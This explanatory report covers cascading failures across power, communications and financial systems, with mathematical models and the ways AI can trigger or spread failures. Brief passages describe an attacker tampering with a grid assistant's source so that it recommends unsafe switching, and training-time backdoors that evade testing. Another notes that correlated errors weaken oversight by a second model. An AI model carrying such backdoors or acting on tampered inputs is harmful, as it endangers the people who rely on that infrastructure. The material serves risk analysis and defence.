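# Cascading failures across societal systems and how AI-driven harms can be traced through them

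## What a cascading failure is and how it differs from a single point of failure

A cascading failure is a failure in one part of a system that causes failures in other parts, which cause more in turn. Examples include blackouts that spread along a power grid and defaults that spread from one lender to the next. A cascade can also cross from one kind of system to another. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri set off a failure in natural gas production in Texas. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes how that failure spread to gas-fired power stations and then to the wider grid, the water supply and the petrochemical industry. People died as a result, and no single operator was responsible for the cascade.

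Artificial intelligence is relevant to cascading failures because operators of energy, water, transport, health and financial services have begun to build it into their daily work. A faulty model can start a chain of failures or become part of one that began with a storm or a burnt-out cable. A risk pathway is an explicit sequence of causal steps from a source like these to a harm in society.

### Components, dependencies and thresholds

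An invented town, Eastwater, has a power station, a phone network, a bank and a hospital. The town is a system, a set of components that work together as a whole. Each of these components is also a system. The phone network, for example, has masts, cables and an exchange. The analyst partly chooses where one system stops and the next begins.

A dependency exists when one system needs another's output, data, location or decisions to work. Eastwater's phone masts need electricity from the power station, and the station needs the phones because its control room directs the repair crews by phone. A dependency that runs both ways is called an interdependency.

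Real power and phone networks are related in the same way, though one may be more fragile than the other. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026) uses US outage records from 2015 to 2023 to find regions that severe outages hit year after year, then simulates the effect of such outages on a linked power and communication network. In the high-impact scenarios, the communication parts failed at 2.5 times the rate of the power buses, the junctions where a grid's lines meet. This ratio comes from a simulation, and in a real region it would depend on details such as how long the backup batteries last.

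Most components have some slack, so a failure does not spread along every dependency. The slack ends at a threshold, the level of stress or loss beyond which a part, or a whole system, changes state abruptly. Suppose Eastwater's station feeds the town through two transformers, each able to carry 100 megawatts and each carrying 45. If one burns out, the other takes on the full 90 and the town keeps its power. Now suppose demand has grown and each carries 60. If one burns out, the other would have to carry 120, so its protective switch cuts it off and the town loses power. An inspector who tested each transformer separately would have passed both, before and after demand grew.

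A single point of failure is a component whose loss by itself stops the whole system, and the usual remedy is a spare. The town of Eastwater has a spare transformer, but its usefulness depends on the load of the whole town, which testing a transformer does not show. A cascading failure, by contrast, is a process, and it may begin at a component that nobody thought was vital.

How far a failure spreads depends a good deal on feedback loops, which are chains of effects that return to their start. Dampening feedback counteracts the first change. For example, when the load climbs too high, an automatic switch disconnects a few factories, which lowers the load and saves the second transformer. Amplifying feedback adds to the first change. When the power is off, the phone masts' batteries run down and the phones stop working. Repair crews then lose touch with the control room, so the repair takes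 longer and more masts fail.

People's behaviour can also create a feedback loop. If a rumour leads some of the bank's customers to withdraw their savings, the queue gives the others a reason to join it. *Systemic Risks* (Lucas, Renn and colleagues, 2018) treats this kind of reinforcement as a crucial mechanism of breakdown in very different systems. Outside conditions pass a tipping point, individual actions begin to reinforce one another, and the larger pattern breaks down.

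### Four kinds of dependency

*Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) classifies dependencies as physical, cyber, geographic or logical, and infrastructure researchers still use this classification. The events behind it included a long power crisis in California and the 1998 failure of Galaxy 4, a communications satellite. The excerpts that Penn State World Campus reprints for its students give an example of each type of dependency.

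A system has a physical dependency when it needs another system's material output, as a coal-fired power plant needs the coal that a railway brings. It has a cyber dependency when it needs information that arrives through computers and networks, such as the signals that control a power grid or direct railway wagons.

A geographic dependency comes from sharing a place. The paper's example is a bridge with a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung beneath it. A fire on the bridge can damage the road, the line and the cable, but the state of the line has no influence on the state of the cable. Geographic dependency is unusual among the types of dependency because it lets one event break several things without giving any of them a way to break the others.

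Logical dependency covers all remaining connections between systems, which in practice are mostly human decisions. When petrol is cheap, more families drive on holiday and the motorways clog, even though there is no physical link between the refinery and the road. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) explain that physical dependencies transfer resources and cyber dependencies transfer data, whereas logical ones work through management. They complain that analysts have used the logical class as a catch-all for "human factors" and have rarely built it into their assessments. This is a serious gap when tracing harms through an economy, because so many of them spread through prices and expectations.

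One relation can belong to several classes. Eastwater's hospital takes electricity from the station (physical), receives test results over the network (cyber), stands on the same riverbank (geographic) and postpones operations after a shortage warning from the station (logical).

### Cascade, common cause and accumulation

Researchers define cascading failure in different ways. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, lists several definitions. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, uses the term only for generators and power lines that trip one after another under overload. Rinaldi and his co-authors use it for a disruption in one infrastructure that causes a component of a second to fail, which then disrupts the second. The broader definition is more useful for studying whole societies, but it makes cascades easier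 to confuse with other kinds of problems.

On a hypothetical day in Eastwater, the lights are out, the phones don't work, the bank has shut and the hospital is turning patients away. At least three different sequences of events could have caused this.

A cascading failure might begin when a transformer burns out at noon and cuts off the power. Phone masts switch to batteries that last four hours, so at four the phone network fails, and the bank payments that depend on it stop too. The hospital has a generator and fuel for one day, but it can't order more without the phones or pay for it without the bank. At noon the next day the generator stops, although nothing at the hospital has broken. Little (2002), in *Controlling Cascading Failure*, separates the directly dependent effects of an outage, which planners can often estimate, from indirect effects on services that deliver less "through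 no malfunction of their own".

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail together because they share a weakness or are hit by the same shock. If the river floods the basements where the station, the phone company, the bank and the hospital keep their switchgear, all four services stop, but none of them causes another to fail. A faulty update to a program that all four use could have the same effect.

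Accumulation is slower. The phone company puts off replacing its batteries until they last only forty minutes. A small outage one winter uses up the hospital's repair budget, so the generator misses its overhaul. The station's most experienced engineer retires and nobody fills the post. The town still works, but with a little less in reserve each year. Then a transformer burns out and everything stops, although hardly anybody noticed when one burned out ten years earlier.

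Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a common weakness and a spreading failure can occur together, and that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. To tell the cascade in Eastwater from the flood, an investigator might start with when each service failed, because the number of failures won't distinguish them. In the cascade, the phones fail four hours after the power because the batteries last four hours. In the flood, the services fail at roughly the same time, in whatever order the water reaches the basements.

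Logs are better evidence than timing. If a mast's log shows that the mains voltage disappeared and the battery was draining before the mast stopped, the power failure reached it. If the log shows water in the cabinet while the mains were still live, the power failure did not reach it. The underlying question is whether the phones would have failed if the station had kept running. Engineers can sometimes answer this by restoring the power and watching whether the phones come back, but a cascade may leave lasting damage, so phones that stay dead do not rule one out.

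Accumulation is hard to see in a single day's records, so an investigator needs years of them. The signs are that shocks of the same size do more harm than they used to, recoveries take longer, and reserves of fuel, batteries and staff have shrunk.

Real disasters mix these patterns, and the Texas storm very likely did. Cold that stops gas production can also freeze turbines and water pipes directly, so some of the later failures may not have been caused by the loss of gas. Engineers also use the term "escalating failure" for one outage worsening another that began independently, as when a phone outage delays the repair of a generator that had already broken down.

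### How systemic risk moved beyond finance

Systemic risk is the risk that a disruption in one part of a system impairs the whole system, or several systems. *Things are different today* (Renn, Lucas and colleagues, 2017) traces the concept to debates about world finance after the Bretton Woods system of exchange rates collapsed in the 1970s. Classical banking rules, which regulators call micro-prudential, deal with banks individually, for example by requiring each to hold a minimum of capital or join a deposit insurance scheme. The newer worry was that one bank's losses might spread by contagion until a national or even the global financial system stopped working. Rules against that danger are called macro-prudential, such as a capital requirement that changes when credit departs from its usual trend relative to the size of the economy.

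The term "systemic risk" then spread beyond banking. The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) applied it to systems society depends on, including health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. The report covered natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but largely left out financial markets, where the idea originated. Limn's *systems at risk as risk to the system* connects the report with recent shocks such as severe storms, mad cow disease, major blackouts and the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2006, according to *What Is Systemic Risk?*, the US National Academy of Sciences held a meeting that brought together ecological and financial ideas of systemic risk. The phrase became widely used after the 2008 crisis, and writers now apply it to climate change, pandemics and cybersecurity.

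Definitions of systemic risk are still imprecise. In 2003 the finance scholars George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott defined it as the risk of breakdown in an entire system, shown by correlated movements among most of its parts. Renn and colleagues object that lighting a match fits this description. A common cause, such as Eastwater's flood, also produces correlated failures, so we can't tell from the correlation whether anything spread. Renn and colleagues also object that the OECD's definition leaves unclear how large an impact must be, and how far a society must depend on a system, before the risk counts as systemic. Legislators have since added their own definitions, and "polycrisis" has come into use for causally linked crises in several systems.

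Despite these disputes, the practical distinction holds. An assessor can judge a single-point risk by examining one component, product or organisation on its own, but cannot judge a systemic risk that way. Suppose that Eastwater's mains fail in one year out of ten and that the hospital's generator fails to start one time in a hundred. An assessor who multiplies the two figures expects the hospital to lose power once in a thousand years. But if floods cause one in five of the mains failures, and every such flood also disables the generator, the true figure is about once in fifty years. The test results for both components were accurate, but the assessor was wrong to treat their failures as independent.

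Sienicki and Sienicki show that the expected total loss in a connected system equals the sum of the expected losses of its parts, whether or not the parts depend on one another, provided analysts measure losses in the same units and count none of them twice. Errors arise when the figures come from assessments of each part in isolation. A hospital's expected loss, for example, is higher in a town where a flood knocks out the mains and the generator together, and an isolated assessment can miss this. An average also doesn't show whether losses cluster. A town that loses its phones, bank and hospital in three different years may have the same average loss as one that loses all three in the same week, which is much harder to survive.

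### Where AI enters a cascade

Power cuts, bank runs and false rumours all occur without advanced AI. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask researchers to establish what AI changes in a specified setting: the likelihood of such events, their scale or speed, the dependencies involved, or people's ability to control them. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), calls AI's risks systemic because they emerge from interactions among capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. This is sensible advice about where to look, but it doesn't establish whether a particular fault would spread.

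AI can be the initial fault in a cascade, carry or speed up the failure, and reduce the capacity to respond. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Australia's national science agency, describes a scenario that includes all three. A grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. An attacker tampers with a source the assistant uses, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks correct but is unsafe. A control-room worker, tired of alarms and short of time, carries it out. The assistant's bad advice is the initial fault.

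The action puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other software tools reuse the same wrong information, so at this stage AI is a link in the cascade. Thapa and colleagues add that physical failures may take hours to spread, which gives operators time to step in, whereas failures that pass between automated systems can spread as fast as those systems operate. AI may also dampen a cascade by detecting trouble early, but even protective systems can become links if several of them react to one another in ways that reinforce the disturbance.

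Recovery then stalls because the staff have little practice with AI incidents and nobody is sure whether the vendor or the operator has to act. The scenario is invented, and Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little empirical evidence on AI-mediated failures that cross between systems.

They also count it as propagation when one compromise reaches many operators at once because they all use the same model. This is shared-model dependence, in which many organisations rely on the same few AI models or suppliers, so their errors coincide. The compromise does spread from the supplier to each customer but, as with Eastwater's flood, it does not spread from one customer to another. The bank's copy of the model does not affect the hospital's copy. Cutting the connections between the bank and the hospital would therefore stop a cascade between them, but it would not protect either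 from a compromised model they both rent.

AI reduces the capacity to respond in less visible ways. Security teams often lack the expertise to interpret a model's output or audit its supply chain, according to Thapa and colleagues, and the tools for handling AI incidents are immature. These weaknesses also do harm before any accident, because an operator without a proper inventory of its AI systems is more exposed to tampering. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds a similar neglect in the safety policies for the most advanced models. These policies concentrate on prevention, through capability tests, release conditions and limits on use, and contain little on how institutions should coordinate once prevention has failed. Mengesha argues that investment in response falls short because everyone shares the benefits while a few bear the costs. He proposes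 remedies from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure, where institutions commit in advance to shared protocols and keep standing bodies to coordinate a response.

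## The mathematics of how failures spread

Researchers often study how failures spread with four deliberately simple models. They describe how many further failures each failure causes, how many failed neighbours a component can withstand, where a failed component's load goes, and what happens when two networks depend on each other. The models don't closely resemble real power grids, but researchers can solve them mathematically or simulate them thousands of times to find the quantity that separates small failures from large ones. Economists have built similar models of defaults between banks and trade between industries.

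Three of the models describe a network, which is a set of nodes (such as power stations or people) connected by links. A node's degree is its number of links.

### Branching

The branching model's two inputs are the number of initial failures and the propagation factor, *m*, which is the average number of failures that each failure directly causes. Failures come in stages. Each failure in one stage independently causes a random number of failures in the next, possibly zero. The process stops at the first stage without a failure, and the model gives the probability of each possible total number of failures. Researchers had already used the model for family trees, epidemics and cosmic rays when *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues, 2006) applied it to blackouts.

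Suppose each failure causes *m* more on average. A single failure then leads to an average of *m* failures in the next stage, *m*² in the one after, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the average total, including the first failure, is 1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*). The table gives this average for three values of *m*. Its other columns assume that the number of failures caused by each failure follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events.

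| Propagation factor | Average total failures | Cascades that end with the first failure | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 30 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 87 |

Raising the average number of further failures that each failure causes from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average number of failures in a cascade. The typical cascade hardly changes, and about four in ten still end with the first failure. A few very long cascades account for most of the average, so someone who has seen only a dozen cascades has probably missed them.

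At *m* = 1, each failure causes one more on average, so the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + … and the average total is infinite. Every cascade still ends eventually, by chance, but the probability of a given total falls slowly, as the total to the power of −1.5. A cascade of at least 10,000 failures is about a tenth as likely as one of at least 100, and it does a hundred times the damage. Dobson and colleagues conclude that near this point large blackouts carry about as much risk as small ones, or more. When *m* is above 1, some cascades die out early (about 69% at *m* = 1.2), and the rest grow exponentially until something stops them.

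The basic model does not include what stops a cascade. The western North American blackouts of July and August 1996 ended after a little over 30 high-voltage lines had tripped, and the blackout of August 2003 after several hundred. None of these blackouts took down its whole interconnected grid. Operators may have cut off enough customers to relieve the stress, or the grid may have split into islands that could run alone. Dobson and colleagues represent this stopping with a cap on the number of failures and estimate *m* only from the stages before the cap.

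Estimating *m* takes far less data than measuring the frequency of the largest blackouts directly, which can take records of 1,000 to 10,000 blackouts. In tests, twenty simulated cascades were enough to estimate *m* with a standard deviation of at most 0.13. That is precise enough when *m* is near 0.5 but not when it is near 0.9, because the true value could then be 0.77, which means about four failures in total for each initial failure, or 1.03, which means a possible runaway.

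Measured values are usually well below 1. In the utility records used in *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017), each line outage led to 0.28 more on average, so one initial outage became about 1.4. Cascading had a larger effect on the share of events involving more than five lines, which rose from 0.2% initially to 2.7% after cascading.

The assumption that *m* stays constant holds up less well. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, studied 10,942 line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. He grouped them into 6,687 cascades and divided each cascade into stages. Most cascades had a single stage. The curve he fitted implies that about 17% of first stages lead to a second, 38% of second stages to a third, and 52% of third stages to a fourth. A grid that has already lost several lines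 is weaker, and an average over all stages understates how likely a long cascade is to continue.

During storms, 3.7% of cascades reached ten stages or more, compared with 0.4% at other times. Some of that difference may come from outages that shared a common cause rather than triggering one another. Dobson grouped outages by time, starting a new cascade only after a gap of more than an hour, so if a storm knocked out one line after another through an afternoon, the outages would look like a cascade in his data.

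### Thresholds

The branching model treats each failure as acting independently, but people often respond to how many others have acted. A customer might ignore one neighbour in the queue outside Eastwater's bank but rush to join if there are three. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) represents this by having each person or component change state once a large enough share of its neighbours has. The model was intended to cover fads and riots as well as infrastructure failures.

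The model starts with a random network, a threshold for each node and one initial failure. It then updates the nodes in random order until no more can fail. A node fails if the share of its neighbours that have failed has reached its threshold, and it never recovers. The size of the cascade is the number of nodes that have failed by the end. Running the model many times shows how often a single failure spreads through a large part of the network.

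With a threshold of 0.18, a bank customer withdraws her savings once at least 18% of the people she listens to have withdrawn theirs. If she listens to five people, one withdrawal is enough, because one in five is 20%, but if she listens to six, she waits for a second, because one in six is only 17%. Watts calls a node vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to make it fail. Early in a cascade hardly anybody has two failed neighbours, so the failure can spread only through vulnerable nodes. It can become large only if these nodes form a connected cluster that reaches across the network.

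Watts writes this condition as Σ *k*(*k* − 1)ρ*ₖpₖ* > *z*, where *pₖ* is the share of nodes with *k* neighbours, ρ*ₖ* is the share of those nodes that are vulnerable, and *z* is the average degree. Dividing both sides by *z* gives a propagation factor for the early stages, which must exceed 1, as in the branching model.

For a threshold of 0.18, the condition holds only when the average degree is between about one and about six. Below that range, the network is broken into fragments, so a failure cannot spread far. Above it, most nodes have so many neighbours that a single failure among them does not reach the threshold. Extra links therefore give a failure more routes but also dilute the influence of each failed neighbour.

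Near the upper limit, large cascades are rare but enormous. Most initial failures land among stable nodes and go no further. Very occasionally, one lands on or beside the thin cluster of vulnerable nodes and causes the whole cluster to fail. Each stable node then has several failed neighbours, so the stable nodes fail as well. In one set of 1,000 trials with an average degree of 6.14, Watts saw only one large cascade, which covered the whole network. Nothing about the initial failure set it apart from the other 999. An observer who had seen a few hundred of the harmless failures would reasonably have concluded that the network was robust.

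Large cascades are more likely when nodes' thresholds vary widely, because some nodes with low thresholds also have many links and pass the failure on. Wide variation in the number of links per node makes large cascades less likely, because the nodes that fail after a single neighbour does then tend to have few links.

The model leaves out repair, and its random networks contain few of the close-knit groups in which people live. Its cascade condition also applies only when the initial failure is tiny compared with the network. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* adds that, with enough initial failures, large cascades occur whatever the threshold. A flood that hits half of Eastwater at once could therefore cause a large cascade without a chain of vulnerable nodes. Watts also lacked the data to check whether real cascades follow the size patterns in his model.

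### Load redistribution

Like Eastwater's second transformer, a power line trips because the load of a failed part has shifted onto it, regardless of what share of its neighbours has failed. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), start from a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of energy or information by the shortest route. The load on a node is the number of these routes that pass through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is the tolerance, or spare margin. They remove one node, work out the new shortest routes, remove every node whose load now exceeds its capacity, and repeat until nothing more fails. They then measure the share of the network that is still connected. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the same rule to lines, which makes it possible to follow a cascade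 by hand.

Five towns, A to E, lie in a ring, with a line between each town and the next. Line A–B carries three units of traffic, one each for the pairs A and B, A and C, and E and B. Every other line also carries three, because the ring is symmetrical. With a tolerance of 0.5, each line can carry 4.5 units.

Line E–A overheats and drops out. The ring becomes a chain, A–B–C–D–E, and traffic between E and A has to pass through B, C and D. Line A–B carries A's four units of traffic with the other towns, and D–E carries E's four. Line B–C connects two towns to the other three, so it carries 2 × 3 = 6 units, and so does C–D. Both loads exceed 4.5, so both lines fail. Town C is cut off, A can reach only B, and D can reach only E. The failure of one line has caused two more to fail, and eight of the ten pairs of towns have lost contact.

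With a tolerance of 0.3, each line could carry only 3.9, and all four remaining lines would fail together. Raising the tolerance to 1 would let each line carry 6, and none of the four would fail.

In the first case, the lines that failed were the two farthest from the fault, so an inspector who looked for the next failure beside the last one would have missed it. Real grids behave this way too. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) notes that many successive outages in the 1996 blackout of the western United States were hundreds of miles apart.

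Motter and Lai found that the outcome depends heavily on which node fails first. In networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few highly connected hubs and a tolerance of 0.2, removing the node with the highest load disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carry little load. When every node had exactly three links, there was no cascade even at a tolerance of 0.05. In a model of the western US grid, removing one high-load node left less than half the network connected, even when every node could carry double its normal load (a tolerance of 1).

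That last result needs caution because electricity spreads over all parallel paths, according to the laws of Kirchhoff and Ohm, rather than taking the shortest route, and because operators can reduce demand during a cascade. Engineers therefore keep the repeated steps but calculate power flows instead of shortest routes. *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026) uses this method. In its simulation, the loss of a wind-damaged line led to 8.6 further line outages on average, almost 5% of the lines that had been undamaged. The capacity limits were screening values, not the utilities' own ratings, and the ring of towns shows that a change in the assumed margin can make the difference between no further failures and total collapse.

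### Mutual dependence

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models an idealised case of interdependency like that between power and communications. The model has two very large random networks with the same number of nodes. Each node in network A is randomly paired with one in network B, and each depends on the other. A node works only if its partner works and if it belongs to its own network's giant cluster, the one connected piece that contains a sizeable share of all nodes. The model's input is the share of nodes that survive an initial random failure.

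In an isolated network with an average degree of 4, a giant cluster exists as long as more than a quarter of the nodes survive. The cluster shrinks smoothly as the surviving share falls towards that threshold. If 30% of the nodes survive, 9% of the original nodes are in the cluster and still work, and if 26% survive, 2% do.

Now suppose each node has a partner in a second network, also with an average degree of 4, and 60% of the nodes in A survive the first shock. The failure then passes back and forth between the two networks in the following steps, calculated from Buldyrev and colleagues' equations.

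1. Some surviving nodes in A have lost their connection to the giant cluster and stop working. This leaves 53% of the original nodes.
2. The partners of all the failed nodes stop working in B. Their loss breaks B into pieces, which cuts off more nodes and leaves 43%.
3. The partners of the nodes that B has just lost stop working in A. A breaks up further, and 39% remain.
4. The damage returns to B, which leaves 36%.

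The next rounds leave 34%, 33%, 31% and 30%. The losses then begin to grow again, and the last cluster breaks up in the fifteenth round. An operator watching the figures during the slowdown might wrongly think that the worst was over.

The process would have stopped if slightly more nodes had survived at the start. For two random networks with the same average degree *k*, the critical surviving share is 1/[2*kf*(1 − *f*)], where *f* ≈ 0.28467 solves *f* = exp[(*f* − 1)/2*f*]. This equals 2.4554/*k*, compared with 1/*k* for the single network. When *k* is 4, the critical shares are about 0.61 and 0.25, respectively. The table compares the two cases above and below these limits.

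| Nodes that survive the first shock | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The coupled pair is more fragile than a single network and collapses with less warning. At the limit, 1.2564/*k* of the nodes (about 31%) still work, but a slightly larger shock leaves none working. Hubs hold a single network together after random failures, but they lose this advantage in a coupled pair because a hub may depend on a partner with only one or two links.

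How far this applies to real networks depends mostly on how strictly one network depends on the other. In *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010) describe networks in which some nodes can function without a partner, for example because they have emergency power. Collapse was still abrupt when 80% of the nodes in each network depended on the other, but gradual when only 10% did.

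Korkali and colleagues object to the rule itself because the networks that control power grids almost always have backup batteries, and a substation that loses its communication link usually keeps running, though nobody can monitor or control it remotely. The two papers also differ on Italy's blackout of September 2003. Havlin and colleagues run the model on a map of Italy's power and communication networks, and the failure of one power station spreads to more than half the system. According to Korkali and colleagues, reports from the time described communication failures that made it harder to restore power, which would have prolonged the blackout without spreading it.

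### When connection protects and when it endangers

Researchers still disagree about whether links between networks raise or lower risk, partly because they have modelled different kinds of link. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models links that carry load. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall at random on the nodes of two networks. A node with too many grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. A second network can therefore absorb some of the excess. When Brummitt and colleagues raised the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would cover more than half of one network fell by 70%.

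With still more links, the chance rose again. The neighbour's cascades had more ways in, and each new link added capacity, so the whole system held more load that could be shed in a cascade. For the same reason, the largest cascades across both networks grew. A grid owner who adds links up to the best level for its own grid may therefore leave the region as a whole worse off. If the two grids differ, for instance in load or age, only one can have its best number of links.

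*Cascading failures in interdependent systems under a flow redistribution model* (2017) models the same double effect with a different rule, which divides a failed line's load between the two networks. This relieves the network that lost the line but adds load to the other.

Korkali and colleagues studied links that carry measurements and commands. They added a communication network to a 2,383-node model of Poland's power grid, giving it nearly the same shape as the grid. They disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of power nodes with a communication link. Every simulated minute, a control centre collected data from the nodes it could reach and reduced demand or generation where lines were overloaded.

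More links made the grid more robust when the communication nodes had perfect batteries, and also in a more realistic version in which a communication node became likelier to fail as more of its local demand went unserved. Links made the grid less robust when a power node shut down as soon as its communication node did. Every added link was also harmful when Buldyrev and colleagues' rule was applied to the same grid. Korkali and colleagues found that the best choice in each version was either no links or a link at every node, whereas Brummitt and colleagues had found a best level in between.

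Their controller always picks the best action for the data it has, so these results cover the loss of control but not a control centre that sends wrong commands. Still, other recent work supports the view that failures in coupled networks needn't keep spreading. In *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026), simulated weather damage spread to 18 to 25 further components and then stopped. That number barely changed between scenarios, so the total damage depended mainly on how much the weather had broken at the start. The result depends on the layout and redundancy the simulation assumed.

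The branching model can measure the benefit and the harm of a link on one scale. For two networks, the model has four propagation factors, because each network affects both itself and the other. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) explains that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these factors determines whether cascades run away. This eigenvalue is the long-run rate at which failures multiply from stage to stage, and its critical value is again 1.

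Suppose that in each of two similar networks, a failure causes an average of 0.6 further failures in the same network, so a single initial failure leads to 2.5 failures in total. If each failure also causes an average of 0.5 failures in the other network, the largest eigenvalue is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. This is above the limit of 1, so cascades can run away, although neither network is close to the limit by itself. If only one network depends on the other, the largest eigenvalue stays at 0.6. Failures still spread to the dependent network, but they don't cause further failures in the first one. Removing one direction of an interdependency can therefore be enough to prevent a runaway cascade.

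The link may also add spare capacity or improve control, lowering the factor within each network from 0.6 to 0.3. If the factor across the link is still 0.5 in both directions, the eigenvalue is 0.8 and one failure leads to five, twice as many as without the link. If batteries reduce the factor across the link to 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.4 and one failure leads to fewer than two. In this symmetrical case, a link protects the two networks overall when it prevents more failures within each network than it causes in the other, and otherwise it endangers them.

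The balance can shift during a single outage. Korkali and colleagues simulated at most 30 minutes, a period in which most batteries would still have charge. Eastwater's phones could help the control room contain the damage only until the masts' batteries ran out after four hours.

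## Infrastructure pathways: power, networks and shared software

Power, water and transport companies depended on one another and on the same software suppliers long before any of them used AI. AI adds more shared components and more ways for one program's output to become another's input. Two utilities with no pipe or cable between them may rent the same model, search the same library of documents and receive the same updates. Thapa and colleagues point out that a model of physical dependencies can miss such connections.

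Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 dealt with what AI lets attackers and defenders do, and only 23 with failures that spread between systems. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of observing such failures and confirming how they happened. Most cases documented so far involve ordinary software and network equipment, so researchers must infer AI's role by comparison.

### Automated decisions and two-way dependence

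Thapa and colleagues describe one hypothetical chain of failures that starts with a tampered forecast. Suppose Eastwater's grid operator uses a model to predict tomorrow's demand for electricity, and an attacker alters the data so that the prediction is too low. The dispatch software, which chooses the generators that will run, schedules too few. The town has to import power to cover the shortfall, the lines that carry it overload, and protective relays (automatic switches) disconnect them. The outage then spreads to the phones and the hospital, even though the dispatch software and the relays both work as designed.

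Many operators keep their control equipment on a separate network so that an intruder in the office system can't reach it. This separation wouldn't stop a bad forecast, which arrives as an ordinary number through a channel that the operator left open on purpose.

People can interrupt such a chain only if they notice it in time. Thapa and colleagues therefore want operators to judge AI systems partly by the time between detecting a fault and containing it. If each failure triggers the next ones within ten seconds and containment takes ten minutes, a cascade can pass through 60 stages before anyone stops it. This speed does the most damage in a system already prone to runaway failures. With a propagation factor of 1.1, one initial failure leads to an average of about 300 new failures in the sixtieth stage alone. With a factor of 0.9, the average total is ten however quickly the stages follow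 one another, and most cascades end well within the ten minutes.

AI and infrastructure also depend on each other, as Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) explain in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Operators increasingly need AI to manage power grids, transport and communications, while AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecoms. Pendleton and colleagues compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, after which they struggled with cyber threats that continue today.

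Data centres can disturb a grid even when their equipment is working properly. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused several voltage dips in quick succession. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own backup power at almost the same time. Grid operators had not expected to lose so much demand at once, but they kept the system stable. AI was only part of the computing these centres ran, but it is now a large reason for building more of them.

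A blackout could worsen itself through AI only if the grid failed when its models went offline and the models went offline when the grid failed. Backup generators at data centres reduce the models' dependence on the grid, and staff who can run the grid without the models reduce its dependence on AI. Pendleton and colleagues expect the second safeguard to weaken as AI gradually replaces human labour and leaves people fewer chances to step in.

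### Shared models and shared mistakes

Shared-model dependence, the reliance of many organisations on the same few AI models or suppliers, is easiest to see when they all use one hosted model, because an outage or a bad update can affect every customer at once. But organisations with different vendors may also share parts of an AI supply chain, which Thapa and colleagues describe as including training data, model files, document collections, software libraries, cloud services and update channels. Eastwater's bank and hospital might buy from rival companies and never learn that both products run on the same model. Tools for listing these components exist but are still immature.

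An organisation gets limited protection from testing its own copy of a shared model. An attacker who tampers with the model during training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Tests that don't include that input won't reveal the backdoor, and every organisation that installs the model also installs the backdoor.

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate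 models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies predate the models of late 2026.

This matters to anyone who uses a second model to check the first. Suppose Eastwater's hospital has two models that each get 10% of multiple-choice questions wrong, with three wrong options per question. If their errors were independent and random, both would give the same wrong answer to about 0.3% of questions. Now suppose that when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 40% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. Both would then give the same wrong answer to 10% × 40% × 60% = 2.4% of questions, about seven times as many. The 40% is invented for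 this example. The hospital would need to measure it on its own cases, since the rate at which errors match doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

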